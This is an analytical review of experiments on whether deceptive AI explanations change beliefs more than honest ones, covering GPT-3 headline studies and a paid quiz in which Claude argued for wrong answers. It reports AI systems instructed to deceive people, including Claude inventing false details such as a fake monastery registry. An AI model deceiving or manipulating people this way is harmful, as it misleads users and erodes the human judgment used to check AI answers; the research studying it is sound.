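# Do deceptive AI explanations persuade people more than honest ones?

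## What the claim says and how persuasion is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent argument for almost any statement, true or false. Psychologists and computer scientists study how much these arguments change what people believe. In the usual experiment, a participant rates a statement or answers a question, reads an argument from the AI or chats with it for a few minutes, and then answers again. Some researchers have the AI argue for the truth in some cases and for a falsehood in others, so they can compare the two.

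Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, made this comparison with news headlines and found that explanations for the wrong verdict moved people's ratings further than explanations for the right one. Other groups have tested newer models and other kinds of question, with mixed results. If false arguments convince people better than true ones, human approval is a poor sign that an answer is correct, which matters to anyone who relies on people to judge AI answers they cannot easily check.

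### What counts as a deceptive explanation

A deceptive explanation is an argument for a false conclusion, written by an AI that someone has instructed or trained to make people believe it. An honest explanation is an argument for a true conclusion, written by an AI that someone has asked to be accurate. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave participants a quiz that included the true statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia". An honest explanation might read, "True. Parliament sits in Canberra, which Australia built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne." A deceptive one might read, "False. Sydney has been the seat of the national government since 1901, and Canberra is only a regional centre."

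A mistaken explanation also supports a false conclusion, but unintentionally. Suppose a student asks a chatbot in good faith whether Canberra is Australia's capital, and the chatbot answers, "No, the federal parliament meets in Melbourne." Parliament met there until 1927, and the model has mixed up the periods.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a mistake of this kind can count as deception. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), some hold that deception must be intentional, while others allow that a person can deceive without believing the claim to be false. Researchers who study language models are similarly divided. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves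 intention out of its definition, arguing that nobody yet knows whether it is useful to attribute intentions to these systems.

Persuasion experiments can mostly avoid this problem because the intention belongs to a human researcher, who picks the false conclusion and writes the prompt. Danry and colleagues define a deceptive explanation as one that tries to justify calling a true statement false or a false statement true. Their definition doesn't mention an aim, but they chose the conclusions themselves when they gave GPT-3 a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is FALSE because..." or "This is TRUE because...". Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instructed GPT-4.5 to persuade as effectively as it could and told it that false information was allowed. Both procedures produce deceptive explanations, though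 probably not equally strong ones.

The reader of an explanation sees only the text. Jones and colleagues asked participants afterwards why their assistant had been wrong. Those whose assistant had given four wrong answers in a row, with the correct answer shown after each, rated "it made errors" at 5.7 on a seven-point scale and "someone instructed it to mislead" at 5.9, so they barely distinguished the two. A mistaken explanation should therefore persuade about as well as a deceptive one with the same wording. But the wording will usually differ, because an AI instructed to mislead can pick the most plausible falsehood, while an honest error is not chosen for its plausibility. Results about deceptive explanations therefore do not carry over to ordinary errors without further evidence.

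A bare verdict is the AI's answer with no reasons. For the Canberra item, a bare false verdict is just the sentence "This statement is false." Experimenters use bare verdicts to find out what the reasons contribute to persuasion.

An argument can also mislead while every sentence in it is true. "Sydney is Australia's largest city, the British founded their first colony on the continent there, and the prime minister has an official residence on its harbour" contains no error, but a reader could easily conclude that Sydney is the capital. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately can therefore pass an argument whose conclusion is false. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this kind of misleading argument paltering. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which is stating something false, and lying by omission, which is passively leaving out something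 relevant. A paltering argument is a deceptive explanation if someone has told an AI to create the false impression. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion.

Many studies call an AI's persuasion truthful when it argued for a true conclusion, even though it was free to make things up. Liu and colleagues used the same general prompt for truthful and deceptive persuasion, and it allowed the model to lie to its partner. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, an automated fact-check rated 11.8% of the AI's claims as false even when the AI was arguing against a conspiracy theory.

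### Three ways to score persuasion

The acceptance rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer is the one the AI argued for. Liu and colleagues call it compliance, Jones and colleagues call it persuader success, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) calls it reliance. Following the AI when it is wrong is called overreliance.

This measure also counts people who would have given the same answer without any advice. Jones and colleagues dealt with this on the last question of each session by having the AI always argue against the participant's first answer, so that anyone who accepted its advice had changed their mind. They also allowed for random switching, and set the chance of it at (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. That chance falls from one half for someone with no confidence to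 zero for someone who is certain.

Belief shift records how far a person moves, whether or not the final answer changes. Let b₀ be the starting belief, meaning how strongly the person believes the statement before the advice, and b₁ the belief afterwards. Let d be +1 if the AI argues that the statement is true and −1 if it argues that the statement is false. Then

belief shift = d × (b₁ − b₀),

which is positive when the person moves the AI's way. The deceptive advantage is the average shift after deceptive explanations minus the average shift after honest ones. Scales vary: Costello and colleagues used 0 to 100, Danry and colleagues a slider from 1 to 5. For their comparison of honest and deceptive explanations, Danry and colleagues also dropped the sign and took the absolute difference between the two ratings. On that version, a participant who distrusts the AI and moves one point away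 from its verdict adds as much to the score as one who moves a point towards it.

Final accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. It means little without a baseline, which can be the same people's first answers or, as in the quiz Liu and colleagues ran, the answers of a separate group who worked alone. On a two-choice question with a known answer, final accuracy is closely tied to acceptance, because anyone who accepts the advice is right if it was honest and wrong if it was deceptive.

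These measures can give opposite results. For example, two groups of 100 people might rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that Canberra is Australia's capital. In each group, 80 people start at 85 and 20 start at 30, for an average of 74.

The first group gets an honest explanation, and the 80 people who were right rise to 95. Of the 20 who were wrong, 10 rise to 70 and 10 do not move. The second group gets a deceptive explanation. Of the 80 who were right, 30 fall to 25 and change their answer, while 50 fall to 65 and keep it. The 20 who were wrong fall to 10.

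| | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief before | 74 | 74 |
| Average belief after | 86 | 42 |
| Belief shift | 12 points | 32 points |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 50% |
| Final accuracy (80% before) | 90% | 50% |

People accepted honest advice 90% of the time and deceptive advice 50% of the time, but deceptive advice shifted their beliefs by 20 points more. Both figures are correct, but each exaggerates the advantage of the type of advice it favors. The acceptance rate for honest advice includes 80 people who already had the right answer. The belief-shift measure left room for 74 points of movement in response to deceptive advice, but only 26 in response to honest advice. This is a ceiling effect, a limit on measured change that arises when people already stand near the end of the scale. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI, the honest explanation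 converted 10 of 20 (50%) and the deceptive one 30 of 80 (37.5%).

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, whether truthful or deceptive persuasion looked stronger depended on the measure. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader, participants accepted its answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the correct one and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. By that measure, truthful persuasion looked much stronger. But deceptive persuasion had a slightly larger effect on accuracy, lowering it by 15.1 points from the 70.2% scored by people who answered alone, while truthful persuasion raised it by 12.2 points.

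### Three claims that often run together

The weakest claim is that deceptive explanations persuade people at all. Testing it requires only a baseline without advice, and the 15.1-point drop in the quiz is good evidence for it.

A stronger claim is that deceptive explanations persuade more than bare false verdicts. The test compares two groups who receive the wrong answer, one with reasons and one without. Jones and colleagues ran a version of this test with questions that participants had answered correctly and with high confidence. GPT-4.5 persuaded them of the wrong answer in conversation 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line hint giving the same answer.

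The comparative claim, that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones, is the one that attracts attention, but it does not follow from the other two claims. Jones and colleagues found a clear benefit from conversation over a bare hint, but no general advantage for falsehood over truth. When participants were very confident beforehand, truth had the advantage.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Danry and colleagues, reports in a single sentence that deceptive explanations were more convincing than both honest explanations and deceptive verdicts without explanations, but these are separate findings from separate comparisons. According to the full title of the 2025 paper, deceptive explanations change beliefs "more often" than honest ones, but the test behind that claim compares the average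 size of the change, not how often people change their minds.

Even when the comparative claim is true, the explanation may not be what makes it true. Go back to the Canberra example and add two more groups who see bare verdicts. Say that "this statement is true" moves people 10 points and "this statement is false" moves them 25. Adding reasons raises those figures to 12 and 32. The reasons are then worth 2 points to the honest adviser and 7 to the deceptive one:

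(32 − 25) − (12 − 10) = 5.

The explanations account for only 5 points of the 20-point deceptive advantage. The other 15 come from the AI's verdict alone, because people change their beliefs more when they are contradicted than when they are told they are right. Detecting this requires groups who see the verdict without an explanation.

### What the comparative claim needs

Spelled out as an argument, the claim that deceptive AI explanations persuade people more than honest ones rests on six premises.

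1. **The measured shift is larger.** Studies have to find a positive deceptive advantage, preferably with a signed measure and in more than one laboratory.
2. **The comparison is fair.** Honest and deceptive explanations need the same room to move people, and arguments of similar quality about similar statements. Costello and colleagues had participants choose conspiracy theories they were unsure about, with an average starting belief of 55 out of 100. In the first experiment the AI raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1, a difference well within chance.
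3. **The explanation causes it.** The advantage has to come from the reasons. A bare verdict, or the mere surprise of hearing the opposite of what one thought, should not produce it equally well.
4. **It holds across subjects.** Headlines, trivia, physics puzzles and conspiracy theories differ in how much people already know and in how easily they can spot a bad argument.
5. **It lasts.** Most of these experiments measure belief within minutes of the advice. Danry and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both list the lack of a later follow-up among their limitations.
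6. **It occurs in ordinary use.** Outside the laboratory people choose their own questions and can look things up, and an AI has to produce the deceptive explanation in the first place.

Even within an experiment, the claim is true only if the premises about size, fairness and cause hold. The fairness of the comparison is most open to doubt, because people who know something about a subject tend to start nearer the truth. The premises about subjects, duration and ordinary use affect how much the claim matters if it is true. If any of these premises failed, the weakest claim would still hold. Even if deceptive explanations were no more persuasive than honest ones in a like-for-like comparison, people who followed them would still end up with more wrong answers than if they had worked alone.

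## Experiments with news headlines and trivia statements

The claim that deceptive AI explanations persuade people more than honest ones comes mainly from two experiments by Valdemar Danry, Pat Pataranutaporn, Matthew Groh, Ziv Epstein and Pattie Maes, a group centred on the MIT Media Lab. Deceptive explanations were about as convincing as honest ones in the smaller experiment, reported in 2022, but more convincing in the larger one. The group described the larger experiment in a 2024 preprint and published a revised version in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

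### The 2022 experiment

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), 128 people each judged 14 headlines on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Participants judged each headline, read an explanation written by GPT-3, and then judged the headline again; no one was shown a verdict without an explanation. Some thought the explanations came from a human fact-checker and others thought they came from an AI, which made no significant difference to accuracy or trust.

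The researchers scored the answers by weighted accuracy, apparently giving more credit for a confident correct answer than for a hesitant one.

| | Before advice | After honest explanation | After deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

On average across the two kinds of headline, honest explanations raised the score by 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 24. The phrase "just as convincing" is based on these averages. The researchers tested each kind of explanation and found that both changed accuracy, but they did not test whether the two changes were equal in size.

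The results by headline type are less trustworthy than the average. The 31-point rise for honest explanations of true headlines has a t-statistic of 6.1, while the 11-point drop for deceptive explanations of true headlines has one of 13.3. If the spreads are similar, the larger change should have the larger statistic, so some of the figures may be misplaced. If the two starting scores were swapped, both averages would still be 24.

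### How the larger experiment worked

Danry and colleagues started with 40 true and false headlines. They showed GPT-3 twelve sample explanations from LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of nearly 13,000 short statements with justifications taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They then had the model write ten explanations for each headline, five for the right verdict and five for the wrong one. A program ranked the results, favouring text that was close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words. The researchers independently checked each top-ranked explanation after instruction from a professional fact-checker.

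They also judged whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be correct. They discarded items at random until valid and invalid explanations were roughly balanced, which left 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. The honest and deceptive texts did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. The 28 trivia statements came from a list of true-or-false quiz questions in *Cosmopolitan*, and GPT-3 wrote their explanations in the same way.

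Explanations matched on length and sentiment can still differ in quality, and some of the honest explanations listed in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, the 2024 preprint, are weak. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the honest explanation was only that Biden had been in Poland in March. The deceptive one denied the visit and added that Biden had seen troops in Germany who might be sent to Poland. For a true headline about a deal with Iran that would not use American taxpayers' money, the honest explanation discussed limits on uranium enrichment and did not mention money. Some deceptive explanations were just as poor. To support the false headline "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", GPT-3 described a photograph of a dead man and supplied a caption with Cheney's name.

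The participants were US citizens whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, at $10.82 an hour. Chance decided whether a person saw headlines or trivia, and whether the AI gave a bare verdict or a verdict with an explanation. Each person then went through 20 statements in random order:

1. They rated the statement on a slider from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true").
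2. They saw the AI's feedback, which was deceptive about half the time.
3. They could revise the rating. The slider started at their previous answer, so anyone who did nothing recorded no change.
4. They rated how much they knew about the topic.

At the end, participants took a short reasoning test and answered six questions about trust in the AI. They learned only afterward that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

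The number of participants depends on the version. In the preprint, 1,199 people took part and 1,192 passed an attention check. At 20 statements each, those 1,192 people account for the 23,840 observations in the abstract. The statistical tables, however, cover 589 people who rated headlines and 610 who rated trivia, a total of 1,199 people and 23,980 ratings, so the analysis seems to include the seven who failed the check. Seven people in 1,199 could hardly change a result. The CHI paper keeps only the headline half, 589 people and 11,780 ratings, although its methods section still gives both older totals. The number fell from 1,192 to 589 because the CHI paper dropped the trivia results from its main text, and it added no new data.

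### Honest against deceptive explanations

Among the 300 people who read explanations of headlines, honest explanations moved the average rating by 0.39 points on false headlines and 0.54 on true ones. Deceptive explanations moved it by 0.68 and 0.94. The difference was 0.29 points on false headlines (p = 0.003) and 0.40 on true ones (p < 0.0001), on a scale spanning four points. Whether an explanation was honest or deceptive accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variation in how much people's ratings changed.

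Danry and colleagues ignored the direction of these shifts, but their other results suggest that few people moved away from the AI's verdict. Each headline could appear with either an honest or a deceptive explanation, so starting beliefs should be about the same for both. If everyone moved towards the AI's verdict, the gap between the two final ratings should therefore be about equal to the sum of the two reported shifts. The gap is 1.03 points on false headlines and 1.41 on true ones, and the sums are 1.07 and 1.48. Nearly all the movement was therefore towards the AI's verdict, and a measure that included direction would have given deceptive explanations almost the same advantage.

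By the same arithmetic, the average starting belief was about 2.0 for false headlines and between 3.2 and 3.3 for true ones. Participants already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations had less room to change their beliefs.

The researchers preregistered their experiment, meaning they filed an analysis plan before looking at the results. Both versions of the paper acknowledge that the plan did not include the comparison between honest and deceptive explanations. When Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues released their data and code in July 2023, in *deceptive-ai*, the accompanying abstract covered the same 1,192 people and compared deceptive explanations with deceptive verdicts given without explanations. It did not claim that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. That claim appeared a year later, based on the same ratings. An unplanned comparison can still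 be correct, and a p-value below 0.0001 is hard to attribute to chance, but the result needs confirmation in a new experiment more than a planned comparison would.

There is no such comparison for trivia. A table in the appendix lists a deceptive advantage of 0.29 under "News Headlines" and 0.40 under "Trivia Items", but the columns must be mislabelled, and the second shows true headlines. The two columns hold 2,336 and 3,664 ratings, which add up to exactly the 6,000 that 300 people rating 20 headlines each would produce. The ratings also divide in almost the same proportion as the headline set, which contained 11 false and 17 true items.

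Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may be more persuasive because they are more novel and emotional, drawing on research into why false news spreads faster than true news online. Their own text analysis counts against a role for emotion, since deceptive and honest explanations did not differ in sentiment. Novelty remains possible, but they did not measure it.

### What the explanations added to bare verdicts

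The comparison with bare verdicts was the main purpose of the experiment. The researchers fitted a linear regression to the final ratings:

rating = a + b₁T + b₂E + b₃D + b₄TE + b₅TD + b₆DE + b₇TDE + error.

T is 1 if the statement is true, E is 1 if the AI gave an explanation, and D is 1 if the AI's verdict was deceptive. Otherwise each is 0. The standard errors allow for correlation between ratings by the same person or of the same headline.

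For headlines, the estimates were a = 1.68, b₁ = 1.94, b₂ = −0.07, b₃ = 0.71, b₄ = 0.22, b₅ = −1.72, b₆ = 0.32 and b₇ = −0.72. To find the average rating of a true headline after a bare deceptive verdict, set T and D to 1 and E to 0, which gives 1.68 + 1.94 + 0.71 − 1.72 = 2.61. Doing this for every combination, and repeating it with the trivia estimates, gives these averages on the scale from 1 to 5:

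| | Honest, verdict only | Honest, with explanation | Deceptive, verdict only | Deceptive, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |

The averages are easier and safer to interpret than the coefficients. The −1.72 that Danry and colleagues give as the effect of a deceptive verdict without an explanation on belief in true headlines is actually the difference between its effects on true and false headlines. The effect on true headlines is b₃ + b₅, a drop of about one point, from an average of 3.62 among people who got an honest verdict to 2.61 among those who got a deceptive one. This comparison doesn't include people who got no advice.

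Adding a deceptive explanation to a deceptive verdict moved belief a further quarter of a point in the wrong direction, from 2.39 to 2.64 for false headlines and from 2.61 to 2.36 for true ones. People who saw a deceptive verdict alone still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones, but those who also saw an explanation rated false headlines higher. Their average rating of false headlines was still below the midpoint of 3, so they did not, on average, come to believe them.

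Honest explanations added less to honest verdicts, 0.07 points on false headlines and 0.15 on true ones. The regression confirms that explanations widened the gap between honest and deceptive advice, by 0.32 points on false headlines (p = 0.009) and by 0.40 on true ones. The published figure of 0.72 for true headlines is again the difference between the two types of headline.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the deceptive advantage came from the reasons. On false headlines, reasons added 0.25 points to the deceptive adviser's effect and 0.07 to the honest adviser's, and that difference accounts for 0.18 of the 0.29-point advantage. On true headlines, the difference accounts for only 0.10 of 0.40 points, so most of the advantage would have appeared without any explanation. These estimates have standard errors of around a tenth of a point, so the exact shares could easily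 be wrong. Still, the deceptive advantage on true headlines looks mainly like a response to being contradicted.

With trivia, explanations had almost no effect. Belief in false statements was 3.48 after a deceptive verdict alone and 3.47 when the verdict came with an explanation. For true statements, adding an explanation to a deceptive verdict lowered belief by 0.18 points, but in the regression, the effect of explanations did not differ significantly between honest and deceptive verdicts. Verdicts without explanations had a larger effect on trivia than on headlines. For false statements, the gap in belief between honest and deceptive verdicts was 1.19 points for trivia and 0.71 for headlines.

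The preprint attributes this to low stakes, reasoning that people need less convincing about things that do not matter to them. But participants also said they knew less about the false trivia than about the false headlines, with average ratings of 2.25 and 2.71 out of 5. Someone with no idea how many elevators the Empire State Building has may just believe the AI. The experiment cannot separate the effect of lack of knowledge from that of lack of interest.

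### Logically invalid explanations persuaded less

For false headlines, logically invalid deceptive explanations were 0.35 points less effective than valid ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

One valid explanation concerned a true headline about the Florida House passing a bill to create an election police force. GPT-3 wrote that the House had not passed any such bill, which, if true, would make the headline false. An invalid explanation supported the false headline "Fauci Awarded Nobel Peace Prize" by stating that Anthony Fauci, the American immunologist, had been honoured for research on HIV, which would not make the headline true. Even a flat denial is valid in this sense, and a reader who rejects an invalid explanation may be reacting to its irrelevance without analysing its logic.

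The experiment gives only weak support to Danry and colleagues' conclusion that training in logical reasoning could protect people, partly because no participant received any training. Of the 11 deceptive explanations for false headlines, 4 were valid and 7 invalid, so the result depends on a few texts that also differed in other ways. For example, the invalid group includes the headline about Cheney's execution, which would have been hard to defend with any argument. The regression table also covers all 11,780 ratings, including those of people who saw no explanation, although according to the text, the analysis includes only people who saw one.

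A follow-up analysis offers some support for the finding. The researchers had GPT-4 estimate, from 0 to 1, how far the public would think each premise supported the verdict. Belief in false headlines was 1.26 points higher at the top of that scale than at the bottom, while the difference for true headlines was close to zero. GPT-4's estimates of whether people would think the premises true did not significantly predict belief. For deceptive explanations of false headlines, apparent support for the verdict therefore seems to have mattered more than believable premises, at least as GPT-4 judged them.

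### Reasoning, trust and prior knowledge

The researchers measured reasoning with three items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In earlier research, people who did well on such puzzles were better at spotting false news. In this study, their scores were not significantly related to how strongly deceptive advice affected them, with or without an explanation. Three puzzles are a crude measure of reasoning, so the study could have missed small effects.

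People who trusted the AI more did tend to be more susceptible to its deceptive verdicts. On false headlines, the gap between the effects of deceptive and honest verdicts grew by 0.35 points for each standard deviation of extra trust. Explanations did not significantly change this relationship. But participants answered the trust questions after all 20 statements, so some may have reported high trust because the AI had persuaded them.

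The finding about prior knowledge has attracted more notice. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a public summary of the study, describes people who were confident in their knowledge as sometimes more influenced by misleading reasoning. The basis is a coefficient of 0.18 (p = 0.02) for deceptive explanations of false headlines. Like the −1.72 discussed above, it is one term among several. Adding up all the terms that apply shows how belief in false headlines changed with each standard deviation of claimed knowledge:

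| Advice on a false headline | Change in belief |
|---|---|
| Honest verdict | −0.11 |
| Honest explanation | −0.18 |
| Deceptive verdict | −0.16 |
| Deceptive explanation | −0.05 |

In the other three conditions, people who claimed more knowledge were more sceptical of false headlines. After a deceptive explanation, most of this difference disappeared, but they were no more credulous than people who claimed to know little. Participants reported their own knowledge, and nobody tested it.

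### Why the result changed

One experiment found deceptive explanations "just as convincing" as honest ones, while a later experiment by the same researchers found them "more convincing". The model probably doesn't explain the change, because both experiments used a version of GPT-3 from the davinci series with the same prompts, twelve examples and ranking procedure. The label on the advice doesn't explain it either, because participants in the 2022 experiment responded alike whether the advice was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

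The difference between the experiments does not seem to come from the change of measure, though that is a more plausible explanation. The 2022 abstract reports accuracy, and the later papers report the size of belief change. If the 2022 score is simply the rating converted to a percentage, its changes are belief shifts, and the published averages give 24 points for both honest and deceptive explanations. Converting the later shifts in the same way gives about 12 points for honest explanations and 20 for deceptive ones.

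Both deceptive and honest explanations persuaded people less in the larger experiment, and honest explanations lost half their effect. Part of the general decline could come from the slider, which started at the person's previous answer and so made it easy to leave that answer unchanged. The 2022 abstract does not describe how participants entered their second judgment. The slider would not explain why the effect of honest explanations fell more.

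The choice of headlines might explain the difference between the two experiments. On the same percentage scale, participants in 2022 began with an average accuracy of 58%, and those in the larger experiment began with about 66%, so honest explanations had less to correct. The false headlines in the later set were especially easy to doubt, with starting beliefs equivalent to 75% accuracy. The 2022 abstract does not list its 14 headlines, so it is impossible to tell how many of them were among the later 28, or whether the honest explanations had also become weaker.

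Sample size could also explain some of the change. In the larger experiment, 300 people read explanations of 28 headlines, while the earlier one had 128 people and 14 headlines. With so few headlines, one or two unusually good or bad explanations can shift an average considerably, and the 2022 analysis used ordinary t-tests, which treat every judgment as independent. An eight-point advantage could have gone undetected in 2022, or the advantage found later could partly reflect which headlines happened to survive the selection. The group's public repository holds the individual ratings and explanations from the larger experiment, so other researchers can check how much of the deceptive advantage depends on a few headlines.

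## A paid quiz with truthful and deceptive persuaders

In the headline experiments, people read one short explanation written by GPT-3 and couldn't question it. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paired quiz takers with a persuader in a live chat, where they could argue back. They told the persuader to push for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and paid bonuses for success on both sides. The paper by Liu and colleagues is a later version of this work, with a new title and a second experiment.

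### How the quiz worked

The researchers recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific and ran the main experiment in February 2025. They randomly assigned 354 people to be persuaders and 888 to be quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 answered alone as a control group.

Each person answered ten questions with two possible answers, drawn from three sets of 18:

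- **Trivia** questions were statements to mark true or false. One false statement made Ederle the first man to swim the English Channel, when Gertrude Ederle was the first woman to do so.
- **Illusion** questions set a correct answer against an invented one. Quiz takers had to decide, for example, whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilization lacked a written language.
- **Forecasting** questions asked about events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer than it was that day. Nobody could look up the answers, and the researchers scored them once the two weeks had passed.

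For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The persuader knew which answer was right, except on forecasts, where the researchers supplied only the recent trend. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful" but not whether the partner was arguing for the right answer. The two took turns writing at least two messages each, and the quiz taker had to submit an answer within three minutes and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Because quiz takers gave no answer before the chat, the experiment measures persuasion by comparing groups and cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

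The instructions to Claude described a consensual role-play in which it would pretend that it was always steering its partner towards the correct answer, and would write short, casual messages with the occasional typo. Claude lied readily under these instructions. When the task was to deny that Darwin sailed on the Beagle, it told a quiz taker that the ship was the Endeavour and claimed to remember this from a class on the history of science. When another quiz taker asked for the documents showing that "Luther" was the German reformer's first name, Claude cited a monastery registry in Erfurt with an entry for "Brother Luther". Human persuaders also invented details. One said Darwin's ship was the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

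Every participant earned £5 for about half an hour. The researchers paid £10 bonuses to the 50 most successful human persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner, and the 25 most accurate quiz takers who worked alone. A human persuader had about a one-in-seven chance of tripling their pay.

### Results for each group

| Persuader | Argued for | Acceptance rate | Final accuracy | Difference from answering alone |
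|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

All four differences from the control group are statistically significant, so human partners and Claude could both help people and mislead them. Truthful and deceptive advice were equally common, so the effects largely cancelled out over a whole quiz. People with a human partner averaged 70.2%, the same as people who worked alone, and people with Claude averaged a little under 69%.

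Acceptance and accuracy do not match exactly because of the forecasting questions. Nobody knew the right answers in advance, so the researchers counted a persuader as truthful if they were assigned to argue that the recent trend would continue. The trend continued for 14 of the 18 questions. On the other four, quiz takers who accepted "truthful" advice got the answer wrong.

### One dataset, two headlines

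People accepted truthful advice more often than deceptive advice, but deceptive advice changed their accuracy more. The same table could therefore be used to argue that either truth or falsehood is more persuasive, though neither result is good evidence for such a claim.

The acceptance rates mostly reflect what people already knew. If every quiz taker had ignored their partner, they would still have given the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8% of the time, so truthful persuaders would appear to lead by about 40 points without having persuaded anyone. With Claude as the partner, quiz takers gave the right answer 82.4% of the time after truthful advice and the wrong answer 44.9% of the time after deceptive advice. This 37.5-point lead is slightly smaller than the lead would have been if everyone had ignored the advice.

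The shortfall of about 3 points is the deceptive advantage in accuracy, and it is too small to rely on. Write C for the control group's accuracy, T for accuracy after truthful advice and D for accuracy after deceptive advice. Then

deceptive effect − truthful effect = (C − D) − (T − C) = 2C − T − D.

Liu and colleagues found that this difference was 2.8 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They had not planned the comparison in advance. Their test also seems to overstate the evidence, because it implies a standard error of about 2 points, which is what the spread of T and D alone would produce if the control group's 70.2% were exact. But that figure comes from only 180 people, and the formula counts it twice. Allowing for this raises the standard error to more than 3 points, which is larger than the difference itself. For human persuaders, the difference was almost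 exactly zero.

The size of the difference also depends on which questions are in the quiz. The researchers repeated the analysis without the forecasts, and again without the 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group answered correctly.

| Questions included | Truthful Claude | Deceptive Claude |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Without the 18 forecasts | about +14 | about −19 |
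| Without the 12 easiest | +15.3 | −10.9 |

Without the easiest questions, truthful persuasion has the larger effect. If every question counts equally, these figures imply that on the 12 easy questions deceptive advice lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while truthful advice raised it by only 1, because almost everyone knew the answers and there was little room to improve. The researchers planned this exclusion before they saw the data. It slightly favours truthful persuasion, since some of the 12 questions probably looked easy only because the few dozen people who answered them alone were lucky, but that bias is unlikely to explain a swing of 7 points. On a log-odds scale, which is another way to adjust for accuracy being near 0% or 100%, the two effects in the full quiz are almost equal.

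Removing the forecasts has the opposite effect. People working alone got about 80% of the trivia and illusion questions right, which implies that they got only about half the forecasts right. The quiz is therefore easier without the forecasts, and a deceptive persuader has more correct answers to overturn.

Quiz takers with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while those working alone could move on after 20 seconds. If the extra time helped people remember or work out answers, it raised accuracy after both honest and deceptive advice. The true benefit of honest persuasion would then be smaller than 12.2 points, and the true harm of deception larger than 15.1.

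Deceptive advice also had the most success on forecasts. People accepted about 57% of Claude's arguments against the recent trend, compared with 40% of its arguments for wrong answers to trivia and illusion questions (both figures are calculated from the published averages). That fits the idea that people resist falsehoods mainly because they already know the right answer. But arguing that a trend will reverse is hardly deception in the ordinary sense, since the outcome is not yet known.

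### How the AI compared with human persuaders

Claude won more acceptance than the human persuaders did, by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and 10.3 when arguing for the wrong one. The difference between these leads is probably due to a ceiling effect rather than a special talent for deception, because human persuaders already got 85% acceptance for right answers, which left Claude little room to beat them. Claude's lead was nearly the same for right and wrong answers when the researchers measured it in odds, analysing individual answers and leaving out the easiest questions. Having Claude as the persuader multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.54 for right answers and by 1.64 for wrong ones.

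Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people by sounding more certain. Its messages averaged 29 words, against 13 for the human persuaders, and contained more words like "absolutely" and "completely". Humans used hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often. One human, arguing that Edvard Munch's famous painting was *The Scream*, admitted to not knowing the alternative, "The Ballet of the Swan", whereas Claude said straight away that no such painting existed. A language model can easily sound confident whichever answer it is defending, so this would explain Claude's lead over humans without implying that falsehood has any advantage over truth.

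The human persuaders were untrained online participants who were offered a modest bonus. Skilled humans would probably still have lost, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Claude's lead over humans in the quiz shrank as the questions went on, though.

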